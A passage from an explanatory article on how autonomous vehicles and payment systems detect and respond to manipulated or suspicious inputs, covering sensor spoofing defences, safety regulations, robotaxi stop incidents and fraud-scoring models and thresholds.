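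Hiding a real vehicle was worse. When the car ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the braking system treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 17 metres in that time.

Simple changes to the braking rules helped considerably, without any attempt to detect the attack:

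| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Require an obstacle in three frames in a row before emergency braking | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit how quickly the braking force can change | Ended repeated braking and accelerating in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Motorway collisions with a hidden vehicle fell from 27.3% to 9.4% |
| All three together | 68.9% fewer collisions and 54.1% fewer false emergency stops |

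The third change, a mild safe mode, seems the most useful of the three. It made journeys 6.8% longer and prevented about two thirds of the collisions caused by a hidden vehicle. The three-frame rule, like any persistence rule, delays the response to real obstacles, and Ganiuly and colleagues do not report that delay separately. The rule also would not help against an attack that lasts, such as the false wall in Sato and colleagues' trial.

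The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper first reports that emergency braking without false data never exceeded 6.0 m/s², but later that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases. The general pattern is still plausible, because a braking system that reacts to each detection separately will brake for brief phantoms and restart its assessment after brief gaps in detection.

### Driving on

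A car that could replace the false data would not need to stop. For drones and small robots, researchers have built recovery systems that replace the suspect sensor's reading with a predicted position. Prediction errors add up, so these systems can only be relied on until a human takes over. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and the motion model in the SAVIOR test was wrong by a metre after one second.

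A car could also compare its LiDAR scan with those of nearby vehicles, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. A laser spoofer can usually target only one LiDAR at a time, so a false obstacle should be missing from the other scans.

The method has four steps:

1. The car removes the ground and known structures, such as walls, from its own scan and those of its neighbours.
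2. For each obstacle, it marks an occupied area, which includes both the obstacle and the space hidden behind it.
3. It compares the areas. If a neighbour can see that a supposedly occupied area is empty, the obstacle is false. If there are laser points that belong to no detected object, they may be signs of an attack that hides a real one.
4. It redraws the area that it must avoid and plans a path around it.

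If the method's assumptions hold, the redrawn area provably contains every real obstacle. In simulation, the method correctly identified each type of attack, and the car reached its destination while avoiding an obstacle.

However, this approach relies on demanding assumptions: there is at most one attack at a time, the car knows its own position, and a neighbour can see the relevant area. If no neighbour can see behind the false points, the car cannot confirm that the space is empty and has to treat it as dangerous. Tsai and colleagues point out that comparing data between vehicles also fails when no other vehicle is within range. The messages would also need protection, since an attacker posing as a neighbouring car might report a false obstacle or hide a real one.

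For now, continuing to drive looks realistic mainly when a car loses a sensor it can do without for a while, as in the GPS design that navigates by LiDAR until the next authentication message. When the alarm concerns the only reliable source of information the car needs constantly, such as its position in the lane, slowing down and stopping remain the better-tested options.

### What the rules require

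The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It means a stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Stopping on the shoulder or in the lane can qualify. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, which include robotaxis, the automated system must be able to reach this state without human help. J3016 is a set of definitions, not a law, and it doesn't specify which faults or attacks should lead to a stop.

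UN Regulation 157 is binding in the countries that apply it, but covers only automated lane-keeping systems, in which a driver must remain available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may do so immediately. The car then slows in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², the same limit as in LD3. If it can't detect the lane markings, it must keep to a suitable path that takes account of the traffic and the road.

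UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have processes for monitoring, detecting and responding to cyberattacks on their vehicles, and to build in measures that detect and prevent them. Its list of example threats includes false GNSS messages, but it sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't specify whether a car should slow down or stop. It also may not cover every sensor attack. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's "electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a LiDAR probably fits that definition, but a sticker on a stop sign may not.

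A broader UN regulation on automated driving, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that a UN body adopted the text on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to test their systems, submit their safety management to audits, monitor vehicles in use and record data. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the draft counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

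A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries under a separate agreement, including the US, and takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relies on manufacturers to demonstrate safety instead of setting explicit performance figures. A manufacturer could therefore choose how its vehicles respond to a suspect sensor, but would have to justify that choice. US regulators are updating their voluntary guidance, including on remote assistance, and are accepting comments until July 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

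The new UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition", which is arguably more accurate for a car standing in a motorway lane. What the term requires is still under discussion, and in September 2026 the UK listed open questions about its definition, how to assess the risk, and what a vehicle must do after reaching the condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from the organisation behind J3016, noted in April that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place or define what an unsafe place was. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end driving systems need separate requirements, partly because it is hard to reconstruct why such a system acted as it did.

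## What have alarms and emergency stops done on public roads?

Autonomous vehicles in service have often stopped, braked or pulled over because their software was unsure or mistaken. None of the best-documented cases is reported to have involved an attack, so they reveal little about how well monitors detect spoofing. They are better evidence about the effects of the response, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks traffic whatever the reason it stopped.

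In some cases, cars stopped or slowed unnecessarily or for too long. In others, they kept moving when they should have stopped.

| Event | Error | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | The car moved when it should have stayed still | Severe injuries to a pedestrian |
| Unexpected braking in Teslas, from 2021 | Cars slowed for no visible reason | No collisions identified |
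| Waymo and Zoox test vehicles, 2024–2025 | Cars braked or swerved suddenly, sometimes for nothing | At least 24 injuries |
| Waymo stoppages, December 2025 | Cars waited too long for remote help | Congestion and some obstructed emergency vehicles |
| Waymo freeway closures, April–November 2026 | Cars drove into closed lanes | No collisions or injuries in the November closure |

### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

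On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants:

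| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a restricted mode, which slows the car gradually |
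| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The first stop was the right response, though Koopman argues that the car should have braked earlier. The car then dragged the woman while pulling over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on factors such as where the car had been hit and how severe the collision seemed. It pulled over because it had wrongly detected a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the consultants also found errors about the woman's location and the car's own position. An uncertain position is one reason not to pull over, and this collision shows that not knowing what is beneath and beside the car is another.

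One internal check did limit the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel spin, and the car reacted to the abnormal motion without recognising that a person was there. Without this check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A check can therefore be useful even if it can't identify the cause of a problem, although this one took four seconds from the start of the pullover.

Remote staff connected quickly, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help before moving after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suspects, plausibly, that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

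Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated it so that the car would have stayed still in this situation. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault this rare is hard to find by driving. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show that it happens less than once every 10 million miles.

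### Braking for nothing

Slowing down is a milder response than stopping, but many drivers have complained about unnecessary slowdowns. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated reports that Tesla cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while using cruise control or the company's driver-assistance systems. Drivers call this phantom braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation in June after more than four years, covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. NHTSA identified no collisions.

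The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², a little gentler than the 4 m/s² that LD3 uses for its emergency stop. But LD3 brakes to a standstill, while the Teslas did not stop completely and their drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator. The investigation suggests that a brief, unnecessary slowdown is fairly safe when a driver can cancel it, but it is much weaker evidence that a driverless robotaxi can safely brake to a halt on a motorway.

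NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Many complaints also described sunny roads with shadows. This fits the idea that radar had been filtering out false camera detections, but the agency did not establish a cause.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It is hard to infer error rates from these counts because complaints also rose around recalls and news coverage. NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

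Hard braking can injure people in a car even if nothing hits it. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US government. They list at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in test vehicles from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

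Zoox test drivers said that in July 2026 their vehicles were still braking too hard when the software detected something that wasn't there. One employee said the whole system sometimes shut down, which caused abrupt braking even at high speed. A car might respond similarly if a monitor rejected all its sensor data at once.

Not all of these injuries came from false alarms. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path, which may well have been necessary. Richman doesn't report hours or miles driven, so the injuries can't be converted into a rate. They do show that the harm from a false alarm, C in the earlier formula, includes injuries inside the car as well as rear-end collisions.

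### 1,593 stops in eleven hours

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

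Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, a more detailed account the following month:

- Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area.
- The cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal, and remote staff took longer to answer.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking cars or sending them back to depots faster.
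- The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually.

The stops add up to at least 53 hours, and at most 63 of them ended in manual retrieval. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary congestion and vehicles waiting behind other vehicles, so the number caused by waiting for remote staff is unknown. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave only the two-minute minimum and did not say how many remote staff were working.

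A small overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. (All these figures are invented. In practice the queue would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a waiting car sends no new requests.)

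Remote help works well when cars need it at different times. A power cut, flood or wide-area GPS attack makes many cars need it at once, and may also cut the connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, though Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of help requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the delays, although Waymo had also designed the cars to depend on a human answer.

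Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. Both measures suit power cuts, but a surge of alarms about LiDAR data would need different handling, because staff couldn't simply tell the cars to carry on.

### A reason to cause false alarms

One stopped car can block a lane, and several can block an ambulance's route. Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" during the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its later filing, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand.

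Stopped robotaxis can also block each other in. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as a separate case, because a car told to proceed can't move while the car in front is still waiting for its own instructions.

These effects give an attacker a reason to trigger a monitor instead of evading it. False data usually have to be convincing enough to get through sensor fusion and tracking to cause a crash, but a crude disturbance that any good monitor would detect could be enough to stop a cautious car. A more sensitive monitor would make the car easier to stop this way.

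Such an attack could stop one car or many, depending on what it interferes with. A laser device that tracks a single LiDAR can stop one car, which might still matter on a bridge or outside a fire station. A radio transmitter can affect satellite reception for every car in range. It could block many streets if those cars all stopped at the first GNSS alarm, but would achieve little if they continued on their other sensors, as Autogo said its cars did in Abu Dhabi. False alarms could also keep remote staff busy while a car elsewhere has a real emergency. There seems to be no public case of anyone stopping a fleet this way.

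Under rules that California approved in April 2026, emergency officials can electronically order robotaxis to avoid or leave an area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must direct their fleets to comply within two minutes, and answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This should help with cars that still work normally, but a car that has stopped because it has detected unreliable sensor data may be unable to leave. The orders are also a new input that someone might try to forge, so companies need to verify who sent them.

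### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble in 2026 came from cars that failed to stop or turn away. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. In May, seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. According to The Washington Times (2026), the recall report gave two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

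An earlier recall involved 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose response to standing water was too weak, because their software could slow down and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). In April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Slowing down is a sensible first response to an uncertain hazard, but it only helps if the car then decides correctly whether to continue.

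Waymo's cars still had trouble with construction zones after the June software update. On 5 November, three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. To return, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

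Another recall, on 20 November, covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. If the car obeys anyone with a raised hand, people can easily stop or misdirect it, a form of spoofing that needs no electronics. But a car that ignores such people may drive into a real closure.

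Even a perfect monitor for manipulated data would probably not have prevented the construction-zone incidents, because the cones, signs and patrol cars were real and there is no indication that the sensors gave false data. The software misjudged what it detected or gave it too little weight.

Cars that stop more readily when they are unsure will block more roads, but making them drive on more readily may lead them into more closures. After the power cut, Waymo said its updates would help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". No public evidence connects those updates with the freeway incidents, but regulators who count only one kind of error could push companies to make more of the other.

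### What operators and regulators publish

California's utilities commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help, and companies report data on these events every quarter. Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential. At a hearing in January 2026, it refused to give the figure for the power cut, citing trade secrets, but later disclosed that one figure voluntarily.

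Waymo objects to the measure, arguing that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always tell whether the car really needed help. The objection has some merit, but it applies to alarms in any field, and banks deal with it by investigating cases and recording the outcome. A sample of reviewed stops, sorted by cause, would be more informative than either a raw total or no figure.

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A needless stop that causes no crash may leave no public record, and crash reports can omit the most important facts. Cruise's first report on the October 2023 collision did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian, according to the NHTSA consent order that later penalised the company. Cruise had given the agency a video that included the dragging. The company has pointed out that the law firm's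 review did not establish any intent to deceive regulators in the briefings, but it also acknowledges the review's finding that staff never explained the dragging in words.

There is even less public information about remote help. The number of cars per remote worker, the usual time to answer and the share of wrong answers would help show whether a fleet could cope with many alarms at once. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the Waymo power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance. The California DMV has since adopted standards for remote staff and broader reporting requirements, but the public may not see the reported data.

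As of December 2026, no robotaxi operator appears to publish the true or false positive rates of its input monitors. Waymo publishes crash comparisons and claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Those figures concern the car as a whole, and a fleet could have few crashes while stopping needlessly many times a day. Estimating a monitor's false alarm rate would require the number of alarms per hour of driving, the sensor involved in each, and the result of a later check on whether the data were wrong.

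## How is a payment judged in the moment before it is approved?

A payment monitor usually has a fraction of a second to score a payment, but it can compare the request with months of records about the customer, the shop and the device. Payment companies prepare most of these records in advance, so the monitor only has to do some look-ups and a quick calculation when the request arrives. These companies publish more about their monitors than robotaxi operators do, although many of the figures are improvements relative to a baseline the companies don't disclose.

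### One order, three scores

Suppose a customer orders £200 headphones from an online shop late in the evening. Three companies can score the order before the customer gets an answer. Their time limits vary, and the examples in the table come from separate systems. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit at Ant International, which processes payments for shops and digital wallets. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) gives a second-hand figure for Visa Advanced Authorization, which scores card payments on Visa's network. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank.

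| Who scores the order | Main evidence | Time for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's payment processor | Device, browsing session, basket, delivery address | 120 ms at Ant International |
| The card network | The card's payments at many shops, and the shop's payments from many banks' cards | Under 100 ms at Visa |
| The issuer | The customer's account and spending history | 200 ms at the European bank |

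The bank's 200 milliseconds cover everything from preparing the data to generating an explanation of the score. The model uses very little of that time. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports 0.6 milliseconds for a model built from decision trees. Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, measured 1.2 milliseconds for a similar model's score and 18.5 milliseconds for the explanation. Fetching the customer's recent history presumably takes much of the rest.

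The issuer normally makes the final decision, but *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Visa service that approves or declines payments when the issuer is unavailable.

### Ten seconds for a transfer

Suppose a customer in the EU uses a banking app to send an instant transfer of €1,500 to a new recipient. EU rules require the money to arrive within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order. If the sending bank takes 200 milliseconds to score the payment for fraud risk, 9.8 seconds remain for the messages between the banks and the receiving bank's checks. That is plenty of time for automated checks, but too little for an investigator to phone the customer.

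The sending bank can start collecting evidence before the ten seconds begin. By the time the customer confirms the payment, the app has recorded the login, the device and the new recipient's details.

The newest records may still reach the fraud model too late. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, tested the effect of this delay at the digital bank Revolut. They assumed a delay longer than 99.9% of those observed and removed every event that might not have arrived in time. Neither precision nor the share of fraud caught fell by more than 0.2%. The delay therefore seems harmless for most fraud, but these averages could hide a larger effect on attacks in which the last few seconds matter most, such as a burst of requests.

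### What counts as evidence

The European bank's model uses 87 features, which are numbers or categories calculated for each payment. They fall into four groups:

- **The payment:** the amount, the currency, the type of shop and whether the customer is paying online or in person.
- **Location:** the distance from the customer's home region and whether the payment crosses a border.
- **Device and identity checks:** whether the device matches one the customer has used before, and how the customer proved their identity.
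- **Recent activity:** the number of payments and the total spent in the past hour, day and week, compared with the customer's normal level.

The £200 price of the headphones means little without the other groups of features, because it may be ordinary for one customer and ten times the usual amount for another. The last group, which the industry calls velocity features, helps to detect a thief who tries to spend as much as possible before the owner notices. Visa also uses evidence from the session, such as typing patterns and mouse movements.

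Background information about the account can matter as much as recent behaviour. When Ostroukhov and colleagues added details such as the customer's plan, balance range and date of first deposit to their smallest model, it caught 85.6% more fraud and its precision rose by 46.8%.

Links between accounts provide another kind of evidence. *Graph-Based Financial Fraud Detection with Calibrated Risk Scoring and Structural Regularization* (2026) connects payments that share a card number, address, device or email domain. If someone used the device behind the headphones order with five stolen cards last week, the order is suspicious even if this card has a clean record. But families share addresses and devices, and millions of strangers share an email domain, so a link alone doesn't prove fraud.

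*PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Visa study, describes two charges that show why a model has to combine evidence. Both were from the same group of merchants, which sell digital goods through direct marketing, and the merchant evidence was equally suspicious for each. One charge was for $100 to $200, well above the usual amount for these merchants, and the card's spending history was neither reassuring nor alarming. The other was for less than $10, on a card whose history looked very safe. Visa's older model missed the first charge, which turned out to be a real problem, and wrongly flagged the second. Adding the extra evidence corrected both errors.

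### Who has which data

| Company | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Shop and its processor | The basket, delivery address, device and browsing session | The customer's spending elsewhere |
| Card network | Payments across many shops and banks, and how issuers responded | The basket and the account balance |
| Card issuer | The customer's account and long-term habits | What other banks' customers experience at the same shop |
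| Sending bank | The customer's history, device and app session | What happens in the recipient's account |
| Receiving bank | The age of the recipient's account and the money flowing through it | The sender's habits and reasons for paying |

A large processor can fill some of the gaps in what a shop knows about a card, because it handles the same card at other shops. Card networks make a similar argument for their own services. Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026) notes that an individual issuer may not see the evidence that a merchant is risky. Mastercard sells issuers a score for the payment, called Decision Intelligence Pro, and a separate score for the merchant. The argument serves Mastercard's interests, but it is sound, because the first bank whose customers are cheated by a fake shop has no earlier cases of its own to learn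 from.

The receiving bank may have the most useful evidence about the €1,500 transfer. A two-week-old account that receives money from twenty strangers and is emptied within minutes is far more suspicious than anything in the sender's request. Unless the banks share data, the sending bank may know only the recipient's name and account number.

### Card testing

In card testing, criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. They can then sell the working cards or use them for larger purchases. Each test may look like an ordinary £1 purchase, and if the criminals try each card only once, counting requests per card does not detect the testing.

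The monitor has to look across requests instead. Suppose that a charity's website normally receives 40 payments an hour and a criminal adds 600 tests. The total is then 16 times the normal level, which even a simple rule would catch. At a shop with 50,000 payments an hour, the same 600 tests raise the total by only 1.2%. They stand out only if the monitor finds what they have in common, such as similar amounts, new devices, neighbouring card numbers or an unusually high share of refusals. (All these figures are invented.)

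In 2025, the large payment processor Stripe announced its Payments Foundation Model, which it says it trained on tens of billions of transactions. A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. Stripe cited card testing as an example of the model's value. According to the company, its earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and the new model then increased the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight".

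WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* attributes to Stripe's head of applied machine learning the more specific claim that detection rose from 59% to 97% of attacks on the largest users. The two claims are consistent, since 97 is about 64% more than 59. If the figures are right, the share of missed attacks fell from 41% to 3%, a large improvement. However, they are the company's own figures, and a detection rate doesn't show how many legitimate payments the model flagged.

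Card testing is also hard to label. Stripe says it had to develop new methods to identify test payments accurately in its data. One likely reason is that cardholders seldom dispute a refused payment or a charge too small to notice, so many tests are never recorded as fraud. Stripe also cut the time to launch an updated model from a day or two to an hour, which matters because an attack may last only an afternoon.

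### From evidence to a score

The simplest monitors use fixed rules, such as refusing a card after five requests in ten minutes. Rules are fast, easy to explain and quick to change during an attack. But Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* warns that a rule designed for last month's attack may miss a newer one. A rule also treats a payment just below its limit as completely safe, so most companies combine rules with models that weigh many signals.

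Decision trees are the most common basis for such models. A tree asks a series of questions. It might first ask whether the device is new, and then, if so, whether the amount is more than three times the customer's average. Each path ends in a number that raises or lowers the score. In gradient boosting, the software builds hundreds of trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for this. The model adds the trees' numbers to a starting value and converts the total s into a probability:

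p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that the starting value is −7, which corresponds to a fraud probability of about 0.09%. For the headphones, one tree adds 2.0 because the device is new and the customer is shopping late at night. A second adds 1.2 for the high amount, and a third adds 1.1 because the delivery address doesn't match the customer's region. The total is −2.7, so the fraud probability is about 6.3%. (The numbers are invented, and a real model would have many more trees.)

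Sequence models process a customer's events in order, much as a language model processes words. Three payment attempts in an hour may be three ordinary purchases, or one refusal followed by two quick attempts with other cards, and the order of events can help distinguish them when a count cannot. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used about 500 past events per customer at the bank HSBC, including payments and steps in online banking.

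Graph models use the links between cards, devices, shops and accounts. They repeatedly update the description of each one with information from its neighbours, so a new account linked to several fraudulent ones becomes suspicious before it has a history of its own. Mastercard uses such a model for its merchant score. Graph models tend to be slower. The US banking framework reports 28.4 milliseconds for one, nearly 50 times as long as for XGBoost, and recommends running the graph model overnight. A bank could store the results for a faster model to look up during the day, but they would not include links that appeared since the last run.

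Large language models are slower still. *TransactionGPT* (2025), a study by Visa's research department, compared a specialised model with an adapted version of Meta's Llama 2 at predicting the type of shop a customer would visit next. The specialised model was slightly more accurate and took 0.27 milliseconds, while the language model took 84.9. Llama 2 is old and the task was not fraud detection, so the exact gap means little today, but the difference in speed explains why Fang and colleagues use a language model only to design their system, not to score payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026) is an exception because its language model decides on individual payments.

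### Why decision trees are hard to beat

Tree-based models remain a strong baseline because the features already contain much of what a more complex model would have to learn. For example, "three payments in the past hour, compared with a normal rate of one a day" summarizes a sequence, and "number of cards used on this device" summarizes a graph. Trees also handle missing values and sudden changes in risk at a particular amount well, and they are fast. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), a model with 500 trees scored a payment in 3 to 5 millionths of a second on a laptop.

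*TransactionGPT* provides good evidence that these features matter, and that they matter much more than a customer's payment history. Visa's existing model used roughly 400 of them. Sequence models trained without them performed 87% to 90.5% worse than the existing model. A model that had the features but looked at only one payment at a time performed 7.7% better. Adding the customer's previous payments in a simple way brought no further gain, and only a more elaborate design raised the improvement to 22.5%.

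Some newer systems also use trees. The add-on by Fang and colleagues uses five tree-based models, one for each kind of evidence, and a small neural network that combines their results. Visa Advanced Authorization reportedly combines trees and neural networks too. Banks can also buy scoring software, such as Falcon from the US credit-score company FICO, and run it on their own customers' payments.

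### When to refuse

A score becomes a decision once the bank compares the cost of two mistakes. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and C the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing is cheaper on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (L + C) > C, so the bank should refuse when:

p > C / (C + L)

This is the same comparison as for a car that has to decide whether to brake. If refusing an honest payment costs £10 in lost business and goodwill, the thresholds are:

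| Fraud loss | Refuse above |
|---|---|
| £1 | 91% |
| £20 | 33% |
| £200 | 4.8% |
| £2,000 | 0.5% |

With a fraud probability of 6.3%, the bank should refuse the payment for the £200 headphones, because approving it would cost £12.60 on average and refusing it £9.37. At the same probability, it should approve a £20 order, since the expected fraud loss is only £1.26.

If a bank used the payment amount as the loss, as in the first row, it would approve nearly every £1 card test, even though a successful test can lead to much larger fraud later. If the expected loss on a confirmed card is £200, the right threshold for the £1 payment is 4.8%.

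The cost of a refusal also varies. A customer may tolerate a refused payment for a music subscription but change banks after a refused hotel bill abroad. If C grows in proportion to the amount, the threshold is the same for all amounts. The shop and the issuer may also reasonably disagree, because the shop loses its profit on a refused sale while the issuer loses only a small fee and perhaps some goodwill. Refusal is only one of several possible responses.

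### When 98% means 5%

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning about 5% of the payments scored at 5% are fraudulent. Suppose a model gives the £200 order a 10% chance of fraud when the true chance is 1%. The bank will refuse it, which saves £2 in expected fraud but costs £9.90.

Common training methods produce scores that are far too high. Fraud is so rare that developers often remove most honest payments from the training data, which makes fraud look more common. The correction uses odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud:

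real odds = share of honest payments kept × odds given by the model

If a bank with a fraud rate of 0.08%, like the European one, trains a model on data in which 43% of payments are fraudulent, it has to keep only about one legitimate payment in 940 to get that mix. A score of 98% then means the odds of fraud are 49 to 1 in the training data. In real traffic, the same score means odds of about 0.052 to 1, or a 4.9% probability of fraud, which is barely high enough to refuse a £200 payment.

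Calibration can also fail later without any change to the model. Instant-transfer fraud in Italy fell by about half in a year, so probabilities that were correct at the start would have ended up at about double the true rate unless the banks adjusted them. So a risk score such as Visa's 0 to 99 can't be read as a percentage chance of fraud unless someone has checked it against outcomes.

### Fifty investigators

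Many banks send some payments to investigators instead of deciding automatically. Suppose that the European bank flagged 0.5% of its 4.2 million daily payments, or 21,000 a day. If 50 investigators each handled 48 cases, they could examine 2,400, about one in nine. (Only the number of payments is real.)

The cases investigators should examine depend on what happens to the rest. If the bank approves all unreviewed payments, investigators should start with those that have the highest expected loss, which is the probability of fraud times the amount that would be lost (p × L). A £5,000 payment with a 2% chance of fraud (£100) then comes before a £50 payment with a 60% chance (£30), even though the second has a far higher score.

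If the bank decides the remaining cases automatically, a review is worth only the mistake it prevents. Without a review, the bank takes the cheaper option, so a perfect investigator would save:

value of a review = the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × C

A review of the headphones payment is worth £9.37. For a £200 payment with a 90% chance of fraud, a review is worth £1, because the bank would refuse the payment anyway and would probably be right. Investigators are therefore more useful for uncertain cases than for those with the highest scores. A review can never be worth more than C, the cost of a wrong refusal, so spending £15 of staff time on one isn't worthwhile if C is £10. It may be worthwhile for a large transfer, such as a deposit on a house, where a wrong refusal could do serious harm.

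Some companies decide in advance what share of payments to intervene in. Ant International intervenes in 0.5% of payments, and *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) regularly adjusts its threshold to keep the false-alarm rate within a set limit. With a fixed share, the probabilities don't have to be calibrated as long as they rank payments correctly. But during a large attack, the most suspicious payments fill the quota and the remaining fraudulent payments get through, so the company needs a way to raise the quota quickly.

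### Tests on real payments

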